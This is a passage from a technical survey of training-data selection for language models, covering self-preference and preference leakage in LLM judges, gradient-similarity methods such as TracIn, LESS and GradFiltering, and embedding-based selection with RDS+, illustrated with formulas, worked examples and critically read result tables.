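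A judge's ordinary mistakes can also look like self-preference. A model that gets a hard question wrong often rates its own answer as correct, but a judge that can't solve a problem may accept a wrong answer from any model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability. If the rates were 40% and 35%, self-preference would account for only 5 of the 40 percentage points, and poor judgment for the rest.

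In the JudgeBench experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had trouble spotting its own mistakes. It judged 64% of the pairs written by GPT-4o correctly, but only 45% of the pairs it had written itself. Self-preference can't explain the lower score, since Claude wrote both answers in each of its own pairs.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier findings that self-preference extends to models from the same family and to models from other families that behave similarly. Some of this work links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model. If judges favour text to which they assign high probability, developers should be careful about using a model to judge its own training data, because it may pick the responses it would learn least from.

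How much self-preference affects a filter depends on the pool. If one model wrote every response, as with Alpaca, the judge's bias toward that model raises all the scores and has little effect on the ranking. In a pool like UltraFeedback, which has several models' responses to each prompt, the bias can determine which response enters the training set.

### Reward models and their base models

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model favours responses from the language model it was built from. They collected eight models' responses to 977 prompts and ranked them using reward models built from Tulu, Llama and Qwen.

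Reward models built from Tulu ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models built from Llama or Qwen did, and the same pattern held for Llama and Qwen. Differences in response quality don't explain this preference, because every reward model ranked the same responses. The preference was slight but statistically significant. It remained when Malik and colleagues grouped the reward models by training data, so it comes at least partly from the base model. Training data also had an effect, as reward models trained on preferences that included Tulu's responses favoured Tulu more.

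A developer can reduce this bias by using a reward model from a different family than the models that wrote the responses. For reinforcement learning, however, the reward model should come from the same line as the model being trained. When Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu model with reward models built from Llama, its average score rose only from 54.1 to between 54.5 and 56.4. Reward models from Tulu's own line raised it to about 60. But the same Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among finished responses, which is closer to what a data filter does.

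### Panels of judges

If each judge favours its own family, averaging the scores of judges from several families should help. The benefit depends on how much their errors have in common. Suppose each judge's error has variance s² and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The error of the average over n judges then has variance

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With three judges and unrelated errors, the variance falls to a third. If the errors correlate at 0.5, it falls only to two thirds, and adding more judges can't bring it below half. A panel therefore helps with preferences that differ between judges, such as self-preference, but does little about those they share, such as favoring confident mistakes.

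Having judges discuss their verdicts does not necessarily make them more accurate. ChatEval, in which several language models debate before deciding, scored 34% on JudgeBench, while GPT-4o with a plain prompt scored 51%.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also give inflated scores to a model trained on data written by the judge itself or by a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this bias preference leakage, in a paper of the same name. Two models count as related if one was built from the other or trained on its output, or if they belong to the same family. The trained model, called the student, picks up habits of style and wording from the data, and the judge rewards them.

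In their main experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write responses to the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate student on each set of responses. They started from base models without instruction tuning to avoid habits learned from other models' data. The three original models then judged the students against each other.

For two students i and j, let W_ij be the share of comparisons that student i wins under the judge that taught student j, and let A_i be the average of student i's win rates under the two judges. The preference leakage score is

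$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other's, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. If each student's win rate is the same under both judges, the score is zero.

| Teachers and judges | Student | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | Mistral-7B | 28.7% | 18.4% |
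| GPT-4o and Gemini | Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | Mistral-7B | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Llama and Gemini | Qwen-2.5-14B | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | Mistral-7B | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The largest score is equivalent to each student winning about 69% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 31% when the other teacher is. That difference is enough to reverse the result of most comparisons between training methods.

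Li and colleagues conclude that the problem is widespread, but every large score in the table involves Gemini. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't show that those two are unbiased, because the measure detects only disagreement between the two judges. If GPT-4o and Llama rate the same style highly, each may favour both students, and the score will still be zero.

Other experiments support the explanation that students pass on surface habits. The leakage grew with the share of training data that came from the related model, and it was greater on subjective questions and in the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn recurring features such as formatting more easily than substance. The judges were poor at recognising their own students' writing, so asking a judge whether its student wrote a response wouldn't reveal the problem.

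AlpacaEval 2.0 controls for length, but all four comparisons involving Gemini still scored above 18% on it. Length control doesn't correct for the other habits a student model learns.

### When related judges choose the data and grade the result

Preference leakage concerns who wrote the data, but a similar problem arises when one judge chooses the data and a related judge grades the trained model.

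Suppose a judge's score for each response is the sum of its merit, m, and the judge's taste, t, which has nothing to do with merit. Selecting the highest scores raises both. If m and t are independent and roughly follow bell curves, the share of the increase that comes from merit is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(m)}{\text{Var}(m) + \text{Var}(t)}$$

If merit and taste vary equally, each accounts for half of the increase. Suppose the selected pairs score 1 point above the pool's average and training passes both qualities on in full. The measured improvement will be 1 point with a grader that has the same taste, but only half a point with one whose taste is unrelated.

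Comparing the result with random selection doesn't remove this bias. Randomly chosen pairs are average both in merit and in how well they match the grader's taste, so the related grader still credits the selected data with the full point. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't help either, because a response that matches the grader's taste does so in either position.

AlpaGasus is open to this objection because ChatGPT chose the data and GPT-4 graded the models. A single OpenAI model wrote all the responses in both the selected and the random training sets, so preference leakage in the strict sense can't explain the difference in their results. The difference could still arise if ChatGPT and GPT-4 favor similar responses. Deita has the same weakness, since it trained its scorer on ChatGPT's ratings and used GPT-4 to grade the results on MT-Bench.

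The two problems can combine in a pool of responses from several models. A judge may choose more responses from its own model family, the student then learns that family's habits, and a related grader gives them higher scores.

The experiment by Gondara and colleagues is less vulnerable to one judge's preferences because DeepSeek chose the training data and four other judges graded the models. A lead under all four is harder to attribute to DeepSeek's preferences, although judges from different companies can still share some.

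Tests with an answer key avoid the problem because they need no judge, but they cover only questions with definite answers. For open-ended writing, a developer can use human raters, or a judge unrelated to both the model that chose the data and the models that wrote it. Grading the same answers with a related judge is also useful. If the selected data beats random data by 10 points under the related judge and by 4 under the unrelated one, the other 6 points probably reflect the related judge's taste.

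## How gradient-similarity search scores a pair

Gradient-similarity search scores a candidate pair by how much one training step on it would reduce the model's loss on a target example. A developer could measure this directly by taking the step and recomputing the loss, but would have to repeat this for every pair in the pool and every new target set. Gradient-similarity search instead estimates the reduction from two gradients.

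### From one training step to a score

Let z be the candidate pair, z′ the target example and θ the model's parameters. For a small change in the parameters, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the new loss on the target:

$$\ell(z'; \theta_{\text{new}}) \approx \ell(z'; \theta) + \nabla \ell(z'; \theta) \cdot (\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta)$$

The dot is an inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A plain gradient step on z changes the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z; θ), where η is the learning rate. Putting that into the expansion gives

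$$\ell(z'; \theta) - \ell(z'; \theta_{\text{new}}) \approx \eta \, \nabla \ell(z'; \theta) \cdot \nabla \ell(z; \theta)$$

The drop in the target's loss is the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients. Suppose a model has two parameters, the target's gradient is (1, 2), the pair's is (3, −1) and the learning rate is 0.01. The inner product is 3 − 2 = 1, so the loss falls by about 0.01. The change to the first parameter lowers the loss by about 0.03, while the change to the second raises it by about 0.02. If the inner product is negative, training on the pair raises the target's loss.

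The expansion treats the loss as linear. The largest term it ignores comes from curvature and shrinks with the square of the learning rate. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2025) found that this term was negligible at the learning rates it used for instruction tuning. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual changes in loss for 100 images of handwritten digits, though the network had only 240,000 parameters.

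### TracIn

Garima and colleagues' method, TracIn, extends the estimate from one step to a whole training run. In its ideal form, it credits each training example with the fall in the target's loss at every step that used it. If each step uses one example, the credits add up to the total fall in the loss.

Replaying every step is impractical, so TracIn uses checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training:

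$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \eta_i \, \nabla \ell(z; \theta_i) \cdot \nabla \ell(z'; \theta_i)$$

Here θᵢ is the model at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the learning rate around that time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that using only some checkpoints can make the estimate less accurate. On the digits, a checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients become tiny once the loss flattens.

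The formula also works for an example the model never trained on. In that case, it estimates the effect that training on the example would have had at those checkpoints, so a developer can use the score to choose examples from a pool.

Garima and colleagues mainly used TracIn to find errors in training data. They changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and ranked the images by how much each one influenced its own loss. This score is a sum of squared gradient sizes. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. A large gradient can therefore indicate a mislabeled example.

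### Classical influence functions

TracIn resembles an older method that answers a different question. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated how the loss on a test example would change if a developer removed one training example and retrained the model. For a training set of n examples, the estimated change is

$$\frac{1}{n} \, \nabla \ell(z'; \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell(z; \hat\theta)$$

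where θ̂ is the fully trained model and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other examples would hold the parameters in place.

The derivation assumes that the training loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached its minimum. Neither is true of a language model, although Koh and Liang found the estimates useful on some smaller networks that broke these assumptions. The Hessian for a LoRA add-on with 135 million parameters would also have about 18 quadrillion entries, so practical versions have to approximate its effect.

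Influence functions and TracIn treat duplicates differently. Removing one of two copies changes little because the model still trains on the other, so an influence function can rate both as nearly worthless. TracIn credits each copy for its own training steps. Neither method helps a developer who wants to keep exactly one copy. Xia and colleagues also point out that TracIn measures effects one step at a time, so it can't predict how the whole training run would have turned out without a pair.

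### LESS, step by step

Using TracIn for selection leads to a circular problem. The scores need checkpoints from a training run, but the run depends on which pairs the developer selects. LESS gets around this with a short run on random data:

1. Train a LoRA add-on on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs (passes through the data), saving a checkpoint after each.
2. For every pair in the pool, compute the update it would cause at each checkpoint.
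3. Compress each update to 8,192 numbers and store it.
4. Compute and compress the gradients of the target examples in the same way.
5. Score each pair by how closely its updates match the target gradients in direction.
6. Keep the top 5% and train a fresh copy of the base model on them.

The first three steps take most of the computing time, but a developer can reuse the stored results for any new target set.

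The second step uses updates instead of raw gradients because developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradient. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, m, and of their squares, v. Leaving out a correction for the earliest steps, the update for a pair with gradient g is

$$\Gamma = \frac{\beta_1 m + (1 - \beta_1) g}{\sqrt{\beta_2 v + (1 - \beta_2) g^2 + \epsilon}}$$

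where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change and ε prevents division by zero. If one parameter usually has gradients around 0.1 and another around 10, Adam moves both by similar amounts, whereas the second would dominate a raw inner product. LESS compares the pair's Adam update with the target's ordinary gradient, because the Taylor expansion multiplies the target's gradient by whatever step the optimizer takes.

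To test how much using Adam updates matters, Xia and colleagues warmed up a model on the whole pool and scored the data with both Adam updates and raw gradients. Models trained on the selected data averaged 50.5 on three benchmarks with Adam updates and 49.7 with raw gradients, compared with 46.0 for random selection, so most of the gain doesn't depend on Adam.

The running average m comes from the warm-up and is the same for every pair at a given checkpoint, so it pushes all the updates in a common direction. This may be one reason why no pair in the pool had a negative score for one of the three benchmarks. Nikdan and colleagues keep this shared part separate from the pair's own gradient in their derivation.

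### Compressing the gradients

For Llama-2-7B, each update is a list of 135 million numbers, one for each parameter in the add-on. LESS shortens this list to 8,192 numbers. To get each one, it gives every entry in the original list a random plus or minus sign and adds up the signed entries. It uses the same 8,192 sets of signs for every pair and target.

This roughly preserves inner products. Take the lists (3, 4) and (1, 0), whose inner product is 3. The signs (+, +) give sums of 7 and 1, whose product is 7. The signs (+, −) give sums of −1 and 1, whose product is −1. The other two choices give the same two products, so the average over all four is 3. With 8,192 sets of signs, the typical error in a cosine is about 0.01. In single runs, models trained on the selected data averaged 48.4 when LESS stored 1,024 numbers for each update and 49.7 when it stored 8,192.

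### Scoring against several subtasks

A target set often covers several subtasks, such as questions in different languages. LESS averages the target gradients within each subtask and scores the pair against the subtask it matches best:

$$\text{score}(z) = \max_j \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i \cos\!\big(\bar\nabla \ell(T_j; \theta_i),\ \Gamma(z; \theta_i)\big)$$

Here Tⱼ is the set of target examples for subtask j, the bar over the gradient marks an average over them, and η̄ᵢ is the average learning rate in epoch i.

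Taking the maximum keeps a pair that is excellent for Bengali questions from being ranked low because it doesn't help with Finnish ones. But if hundreds of pairs closely match one subtask, they can use up the budget and leave no room for the best pairs for the others. Nikdan and colleagues instead go through the target examples in turn, picking the best remaining pair for each.

LESS also scores every pair separately, so in the invented pool it could fill both places with the worked pair and its copy. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* keeps LESS's warm-up and stored gradients but also uses the gradients to compare candidates with each other, so it can avoid choosing several that push the model in the same direction.

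### Why raw inner products favour short answers

LESS replaces TracIn's inner product with cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by the magnitudes of both gradient vectors. Xia and colleagues made this change because using the inner product selected very short responses.

A pair's gradient is the average of the gradients of its response tokens. As a simple model, suppose each token's gradient is a part s shared by the whole response plus random noise. Averaging over n tokens keeps the shared part but cancels much of the noise, so the expected squared size of the gradient is

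$$\lVert s \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where σ² is the expected squared size of one token's noise. If the shared part has size 1 and σ² is 16, a one-token response has a typical gradient size of about 4.1, a 16-token response 1.4 and a 100-token response 1.1.

The noise can point in any direction, so it gives some short responses very high inner products with the target and others very low ones. In a large pool, many short responses score highly by chance and fill the top 5%. Xia and colleagues suggest this model but doubt that the noise is independent, since the tokens of a response are related.

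The next example shows how dividing by size changes the choice. The target's gradient is (1, 0).

| Pair | Gradient | Size of gradient | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | **3** | 0.60 |
| B | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.9 | **0.99** |

The inner product ranks A above B, but the cosine reverses the order. For one plain gradient step, the inner product gives the right ranking, because A lowers the target's loss by 3η and B by only 0.9η. But most of A's step changes the second parameter, which does not help the target, so B would lower the loss more if both steps were the same size. The cosine therefore measures how much a pair lowers the target's loss per unit of step length, rather than the total drop.

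In the LESS experiments, the change led to longer responses and better models. The table shows benchmark scores for Llama-2-7B, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Test | Random selection | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TydiQA | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

The inner product did worse than random selection on two of the three tests. The cosine still chose short responses for MMLU, which is reasonable because its multiple-choice answers are single letters.

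Nikdan and colleagues found the same link between short responses and large gradients on four datasets, throughout training. *LearnAlign* (2025) also found it in reinforcement learning data, where plain gradient matching selected much shorter responses and led to worse results.

Cosine similarity may not fully remove the preference for short examples. In *TRIM* (2025), the examples that LESS chose for GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, averaged 323 tokens, while those chosen by TRIM's own token-by-token method averaged 446. The difference doesn't show which average is closer to ideal.

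Averaging over tokens can also hide a few informative tokens among many uninformative ones. Xia and colleagues considered scoring tokens individually but found that it required too much computation. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested it in an artificial setting where the relevant documents were known. With the ordinary loss and all tokens, a plain inner product recovered 1% of the relevant documents. Averaging only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens recovered 30%.

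Replacing the usual loss with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), recovered 35%, and the two changes together recovered 100%. The log-odds loss gives an equally strong gradient on tokens that the model has already learned, so they still contribute.

### The 2024 experiments

Xia and colleagues' pool of about 270,000 pairs combined two collections built from existing language tasks (FLAN V2 and CoT, with 100,000 pairs each) and two of open-ended requests with human-written answers (Dolly and Open Assistant). They used three benchmarks:

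- MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The target set had 285 examples.
- TydiQA asks questions about a passage in various languages. The target set had 9 examples, one for each language.
- BBH tests reasoning. The target set had 69 examples from 23 tasks.

The experiments used a selected 5% of the pool, about 13,500 pairs, and each was repeated three times. In the table, "LESS (7B)" means that the data for another model was selected using Llama-2-7B's gradients.

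| Model | Test | Base model | Random 5% | LESS 5% | LESS (7B) 5% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | – | 51.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | TydiQA | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | – | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | BBH | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | – | 43.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | TydiQA | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 57.5 | 54.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | BBH | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 49.9 | 50.8 |
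| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.6 | 60.4 |
| Mistral-7B | TydiQA | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 61.7 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B | BBH | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

In the paper's results table, LESS beat random selection in all nine rows, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. Xia and colleagues describe the gain as 2 to 5 points, which is more than the table supports. The smallest gain is within the variation between runs. LESS beat training on the full pool in five of the nine rows. On MMLU, the two stronger models did best with no instruction tuning, so for them LESS mostly reduced the loss that tuning caused.

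Training directly on the few target examples was not a good substitute. Llama-2-7B trained this way scored 52.8 on TydiQA, about the same as when it was trained on 13,500 random pairs, but the two stronger models scored lower than before training on five of six tests.

The result depends on the pool, as two further tests show. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, LESS scored 48.0, random selection 41.0 and the full pool 44.0. On GSM8K, LESS scored 21.0, random selection 17.0 and the full pool 30.5. Xia and colleagues explain that the pool contained a lot of maths data close to GSM8K, so selecting only 5% of it left out many useful pairs.

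LESS also beat three methods based on word statistics or embeddings, scoring 1.7 to 3.5 points higher than the best of them. Nayak and colleagues later re-examined this comparison.

More recent gains over random selection are smaller. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, ran LESS on a somewhat different pool and five benchmarks. It beat random selection by an average of 0.66 points with Llama-2-7B, mostly because of TydiQA, and by 0.61 points with the newer Qwen3-4B, mostly because of BBH. With Llama-2-7B, LESS did worse than random selection on MMLU and BBH, although it had beaten random selection on both in 2024.

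### Choosing data with a different model

One model can select data for training another. In the table, Llama-2-7B's choices beat random selection in all six rows for the two other models. They did better than the trained model's own choices in three rows, worse in two and equally well in one. Although training value depends on the model, the trained models' own gradients did not choose better data overall. This suggests that the gain comes mainly from something the models share, such as which pairs resemble the task.

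Data selected with one model does not always help another, though. Xia and colleagues also selected data for TydiQA with Pythia models, an older family that ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The largest Pythia model scored 32.6 with data selected using the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 14.9 with randomly selected data. But Llama-2-7B scored 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7 with data selected using three Pythia models, compared with 52.7 with randomly selected data. These scores come from single runs.

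### Warm-up and checkpoints

Without the warm-up, LESS used gradients from the untrained Llama-2-7B and barely beat random selection, with an average score of 46.2 against 46.0. The standard 5% warm-up raised the average to 49.3, a 25% warm-up to 49.9 and a warm-up on the whole pool to 50.5. The version without warm-up also had to use raw gradients, because there was no Adam state. This probably explains little of the difference, since raw gradients worked well after a full warm-up.

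The number of checkpoints matters as well. With one checkpoint instead of four, the average fell from 49.3 to 47.8.

Nikdan and colleagues tracked gradients while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 10,000 pairs. The gradient directions changed a lot in the early steps and then settled quickly, which explains why a short warm-up is necessary and nearly sufficient. But scores computed at the start of training become less accurate as the model changes. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes a later method that counters this by selecting data dynamically.

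### A Bengali question matched to an English one

Xia and colleagues argue that LESS finds pairs that need the same kind of reasoning as the target, rather than pairs that look similar. In their main example, the target gives a passage in Bengali and asks in what year Bengal was divided. A word-matching method picked a Bengali fill-in-the-blank exercise, and an embedding method picked a Bengali hate-speech classification task. LESS picked an English pair that gives a passage about quantum computers and asks in what year someone showed that they were possible.

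A developer would want the same behaviour with the invented Spanish pair, which teaches the right arithmetic in another language. But the evidence is one example in which both answers are years copied from a passage, so LESS may have matched the form of the answer as much as the reasoning.

Gu and colleagues found that the form of the target examples strongly affects which pairs LESS selects. They made five versions of each target set, with the same content but small changes in wording or layout, and had LESS select data for each. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of pairs in both divided by the number in at least one. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, the versions differed only in the wording of the instruction. The overlap with Llama-2-7B was still only 23%, so two selections typically shared about 37% of their pairs.

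Their remedy is to compute gradients in a single layer of the model, choosing the one whose updates are large but change little when the wording changes. This layer was always near the middle. They then combine the gradient ranking with a ranking by text similarity. The overlap for HellaSwag rose to 49%, but about a third of the selected pairs still depended on the wording.

### GradFiltering

LESS needs a target set, which a developer building a general assistant may not have. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, January 2026) describes GradFiltering, which uses gradients without a target set. The method favours pairs whose gradients shrink during training, on the theory that the model is learning from those pairs.

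The method attaches five separate LoRA add-ons to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and trains them on the whole pool for two epochs. For each pair, it records the size of the gradient in each add-on after each epoch. The score is

$$u = \frac{G_1 - G_2}{G_1 + \epsilon} \cdot \frac{1}{V_2 + \epsilon}$$

where G₁ and G₂ are the average gradient sizes after the first and second epochs, V₂ is the variance across the five add-ons after the second, and ε is a small constant. The first factor is the share by which the gradient shrinks. The second lowers the score if the add-ons disagree, which may mean that the pair is noisy or ambiguous.

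If a pair's gradient shrinks by half, from 4 to 2, with a variance of 0.25, its score is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. Another pair's gradient shrinks by three quarters, from 4 to 1, but its variance is 1, so its score is only 0.75 / 1 = 0.75.

As a side effect, the second factor makes GradFiltering favour pairs with small gradients. If all of a pair's gradients were half as large, the first factor would stay the same but the variance would fall to a quarter, so the score would be four times as high. Since long responses tend to have small gradients, GradFiltering may favour them too, whereas inner products favour short responses.

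Yuan and colleagues tested GradFiltering on Alpaca and on a version with responses from GPT-4. They trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 5%, 10% or 15% of the pairs, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, for a total of 24 settings. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on the full dataset. GradFiltering matched or beat random selection and Superfiltering, another method that scores pairs with GPT-2, in 19 settings. In one of these, which used 10% of Alpaca, GradFiltering scored 1.16 and random selection scored 0.95, where 1 means as many wins as losses against the full-data model.

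Five people also compared models trained on 10% of the data with models trained on all of it, using 100 prompts for each dataset. The models trained on 10% won 44 times and lost 37 on Alpaca, and won 49 and lost 43 on the GPT-4 version. These margins could easily be due to chance. The five people didn't compare GradFiltering with random selection, so the evidence for its advantage there comes from LLM judges, and a judge that favors long answers could inflate that advantage.

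The score does not depend on the gradient's direction, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. In the invented pool, a pair about the Moon and a pair about train speeds could get the same score if the model learned both at the same rate.

### Wrong answers with matching gradients

A gradient score doesn't measure how good an answer is, so an error in the response may hardly affect it. Changing "180" to "190" in the invented Spanish pair would leave most of its tokens the same, so its gradient would probably still point in roughly the same direction.

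One of Xia and colleagues' examples has a doubtful answer. For a BBH task about whether a sentence on basketball is plausible, LESS picked a pair about whether peanuts are vegetables. The response is that they are, because peanuts are legumes. Both the pair and the target involve judging a statement and giving a short reason, and this similarity in form seems to have been enough for LESS to pick the pair.

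Errors in the target set can also affect which pairs LESS selects. The reasoning in the same basketball example treats the Western Conference Finals as part of the NBA Finals, but they are an earlier round. LESS cannot separate the useful part of a target response from the mistake, and looks for pairs that make the whole response more likely.

Low scores are no better for finding errors. Xia and colleagues looked at the pairs with the most negative scores, which according to the theory should harm performance on the target task. One was about where to find the nearest attic, and another was about what to take to a desert island. The researchers found no pattern to explain why these pairs would be harmful.

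## What gradient similarity predicts, compared with text similarity

Developers who use gradient-similarity search assume that pairs are worth training on if their gradients match the target set's. They could instead choose pairs whose text resembles the target set, which needs no gradients. If this gave them equally good data, they would have little reason to compute gradients.

### Embedding similarity and RDS+

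A model turns every pair in the pool and every target example into a list of numbers. The embedding similarity between a pair and a target example is the cosine between their lists. The model can be a text encoder built for search, such as GTR-T5, or the language model that the developer plans to train.

A language model produces a separate list, called a hidden state, for each token, so the software has to combine them. The method RDS+, introduced by Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, averages the last layer's hidden states with weights that grow along the text:

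$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}$$

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of token i and L is the number of tokens. In a three-token text, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Later tokens get more weight because a language model processes text from left to right, so the first token's hidden state contains no information about the rest.

The weighting helps a little. Models trained on data chosen with it averaged 46.4 on seven tests, compared with 45.8 with equal weights and 45.4 with only the last token's hidden state. Embedding the response alone gave 45.1, and embedding the instruction alone gave 43.2. The response's advantage over the instruction is surprising, since some responses are a single letter.

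An embedding doesn't measure how well the model already handles a pair, so embedding similarity estimates the pair's relevance but not its training value. The size of the pair's gradient does reflect how well the model handles it, but LESS compares gradients by cosine similarity, which ignores their size.

### Turning similarities into a set

If the target set has eight examples, each pair in the pool has eight similarities, and the developer needs a rule for choosing pairs based on them. The table shows invented similarities between three target examples (A, B and C) and a pool of five pairs.

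| Pair | A | B | C | Highest similarity | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The top-scores rule ranks pairs by their highest similarity to any target example. With a budget of two, it picks pairs 1 and 2, which both resemble A. LESS uses this rule, except that it first averages the target examples within each subtask.

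Round-robin selection goes through the target examples in turn and picks the most similar pair left in the pool for each one. It picks pair 1 for A and pair 3 for B, which leaves no pair for C.

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving goods from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. Each target example sends out an equal amount of mass, the cost of sending it to a pair rises as their similarity falls, and the pairs that receive the most mass enter the training set. In the standard version, every pair must receive a fixed amount. Nayak and colleagues replace that requirement with a penalty, so irrelevant pairs can receive almost nothing. They set the penalty so low that each target example in effect splits one vote among the pairs, and pair j gets a share of about

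$$\frac{e^{-c_j/0.01}}{\sum_k e^{-c_k/0.01}} \qquad c_j = \frac{1 - \text{similarity}_j}{2}$$

The last column of the table adds up these votes. Pairs 1 and 5 win, and together they cover all three target examples.

Nayak and colleagues also tested two simpler voting rules. In KNN-Uniform, each target example votes equally for its K nearest pairs. KNN-KDE reduces the votes for pairs that have many close neighbours, so the worked pair and its copy from the invented pool would each get fewer votes. Round-robin doesn't penalise duplicates, so if two target examples are both closest to the worked pair, it selects the original for one and the copy for the other.

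### Selecting from 200,000 pairs and from 5.8 million

Ivison and colleagues pooled the full datasets behind Tülu 2, an openly documented assistant model, into 5.8 million pairs and drew a smaller pool of 200,000 from them. For each of seven tests, they selected 10,000 pairs and trained all the parameters of Llama-2-7B on them. Every method with a target set selected pairs round-robin. Balanced random selection drew equally from each source dataset.

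| Method | Average, 200,000 pairs | Average, 5.8 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced random selection | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| GTR embeddings | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| NV-Embed-v2 embeddings | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| LESS | 44.2 | too costly to run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

RDS+ did better with the larger pool, probably because that pool contained closer matches. The RDS+ score on GSM8K, the test of school maths problems, rose from 20.9 to 33.9. But NV-Embed-v2 chose worse data from the larger pool than from the smaller one, even though it topped a public ranking of embedding models at the time.

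The individual results for the smaller pool make the lead of RDS+ over LESS look less general than the averages do.

| Test | Balanced random | LESS | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.4 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K | 16.6 | 21.5 | 20.9 |
| BBH | 40.7 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| TydiQA | 50.7 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| Coding | 27.9 | 19.6 | 31.8 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 80.6 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 33.2 | 37.9 | 42.3 |

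Most of the lead comes from the coding test, which has only 148 problems. Without that test, the gap between the averages shrinks from 2.2 points to about 0.6. The LESS and RDS+ scores also come from single training runs.

Ivison and colleagues then selected a single set of 326,000 pairs from the large pool for all seven tests, picking pairs for each test in turn. This RDS+ selection averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection and 49.5 for the Tülu 2 developers' own mixture of the same size. When Ivison and colleagues instead averaged each pair's similarities across the tests and kept the pairs with the highest averages, the score fell to 47.9. Similarities to GSM8K are generally higher than similarities to AlpacaEval, so averaging favoured pairs useful for maths over pairs useful for open-ended requests.

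They repeated the experiment with data from the newer Tülu 3, choosing 939,000 of 4.8 million pairs to train Llama-3.1-8B. RDS+ averaged 76.1 and balanced random selection 74.7. When questions from Arena-Hard replaced examples from the seven tests as the target set, the RDS+ average dropped to 67.3, and its TydiQA score fell from 72.1 to 49.4. The same change had lowered the average by only half a point with the Tülu 2 pool.

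RDS+ doesn't need embeddings from the model that will be trained on the data. Ivison and colleagues used each of eight models to select data for eight models, and the data selected with Llama-2-7B was the best on average. This fits the view that RDS+ finds relevant text rather than gaps in a particular model's abilities.

### Ten bands of distance

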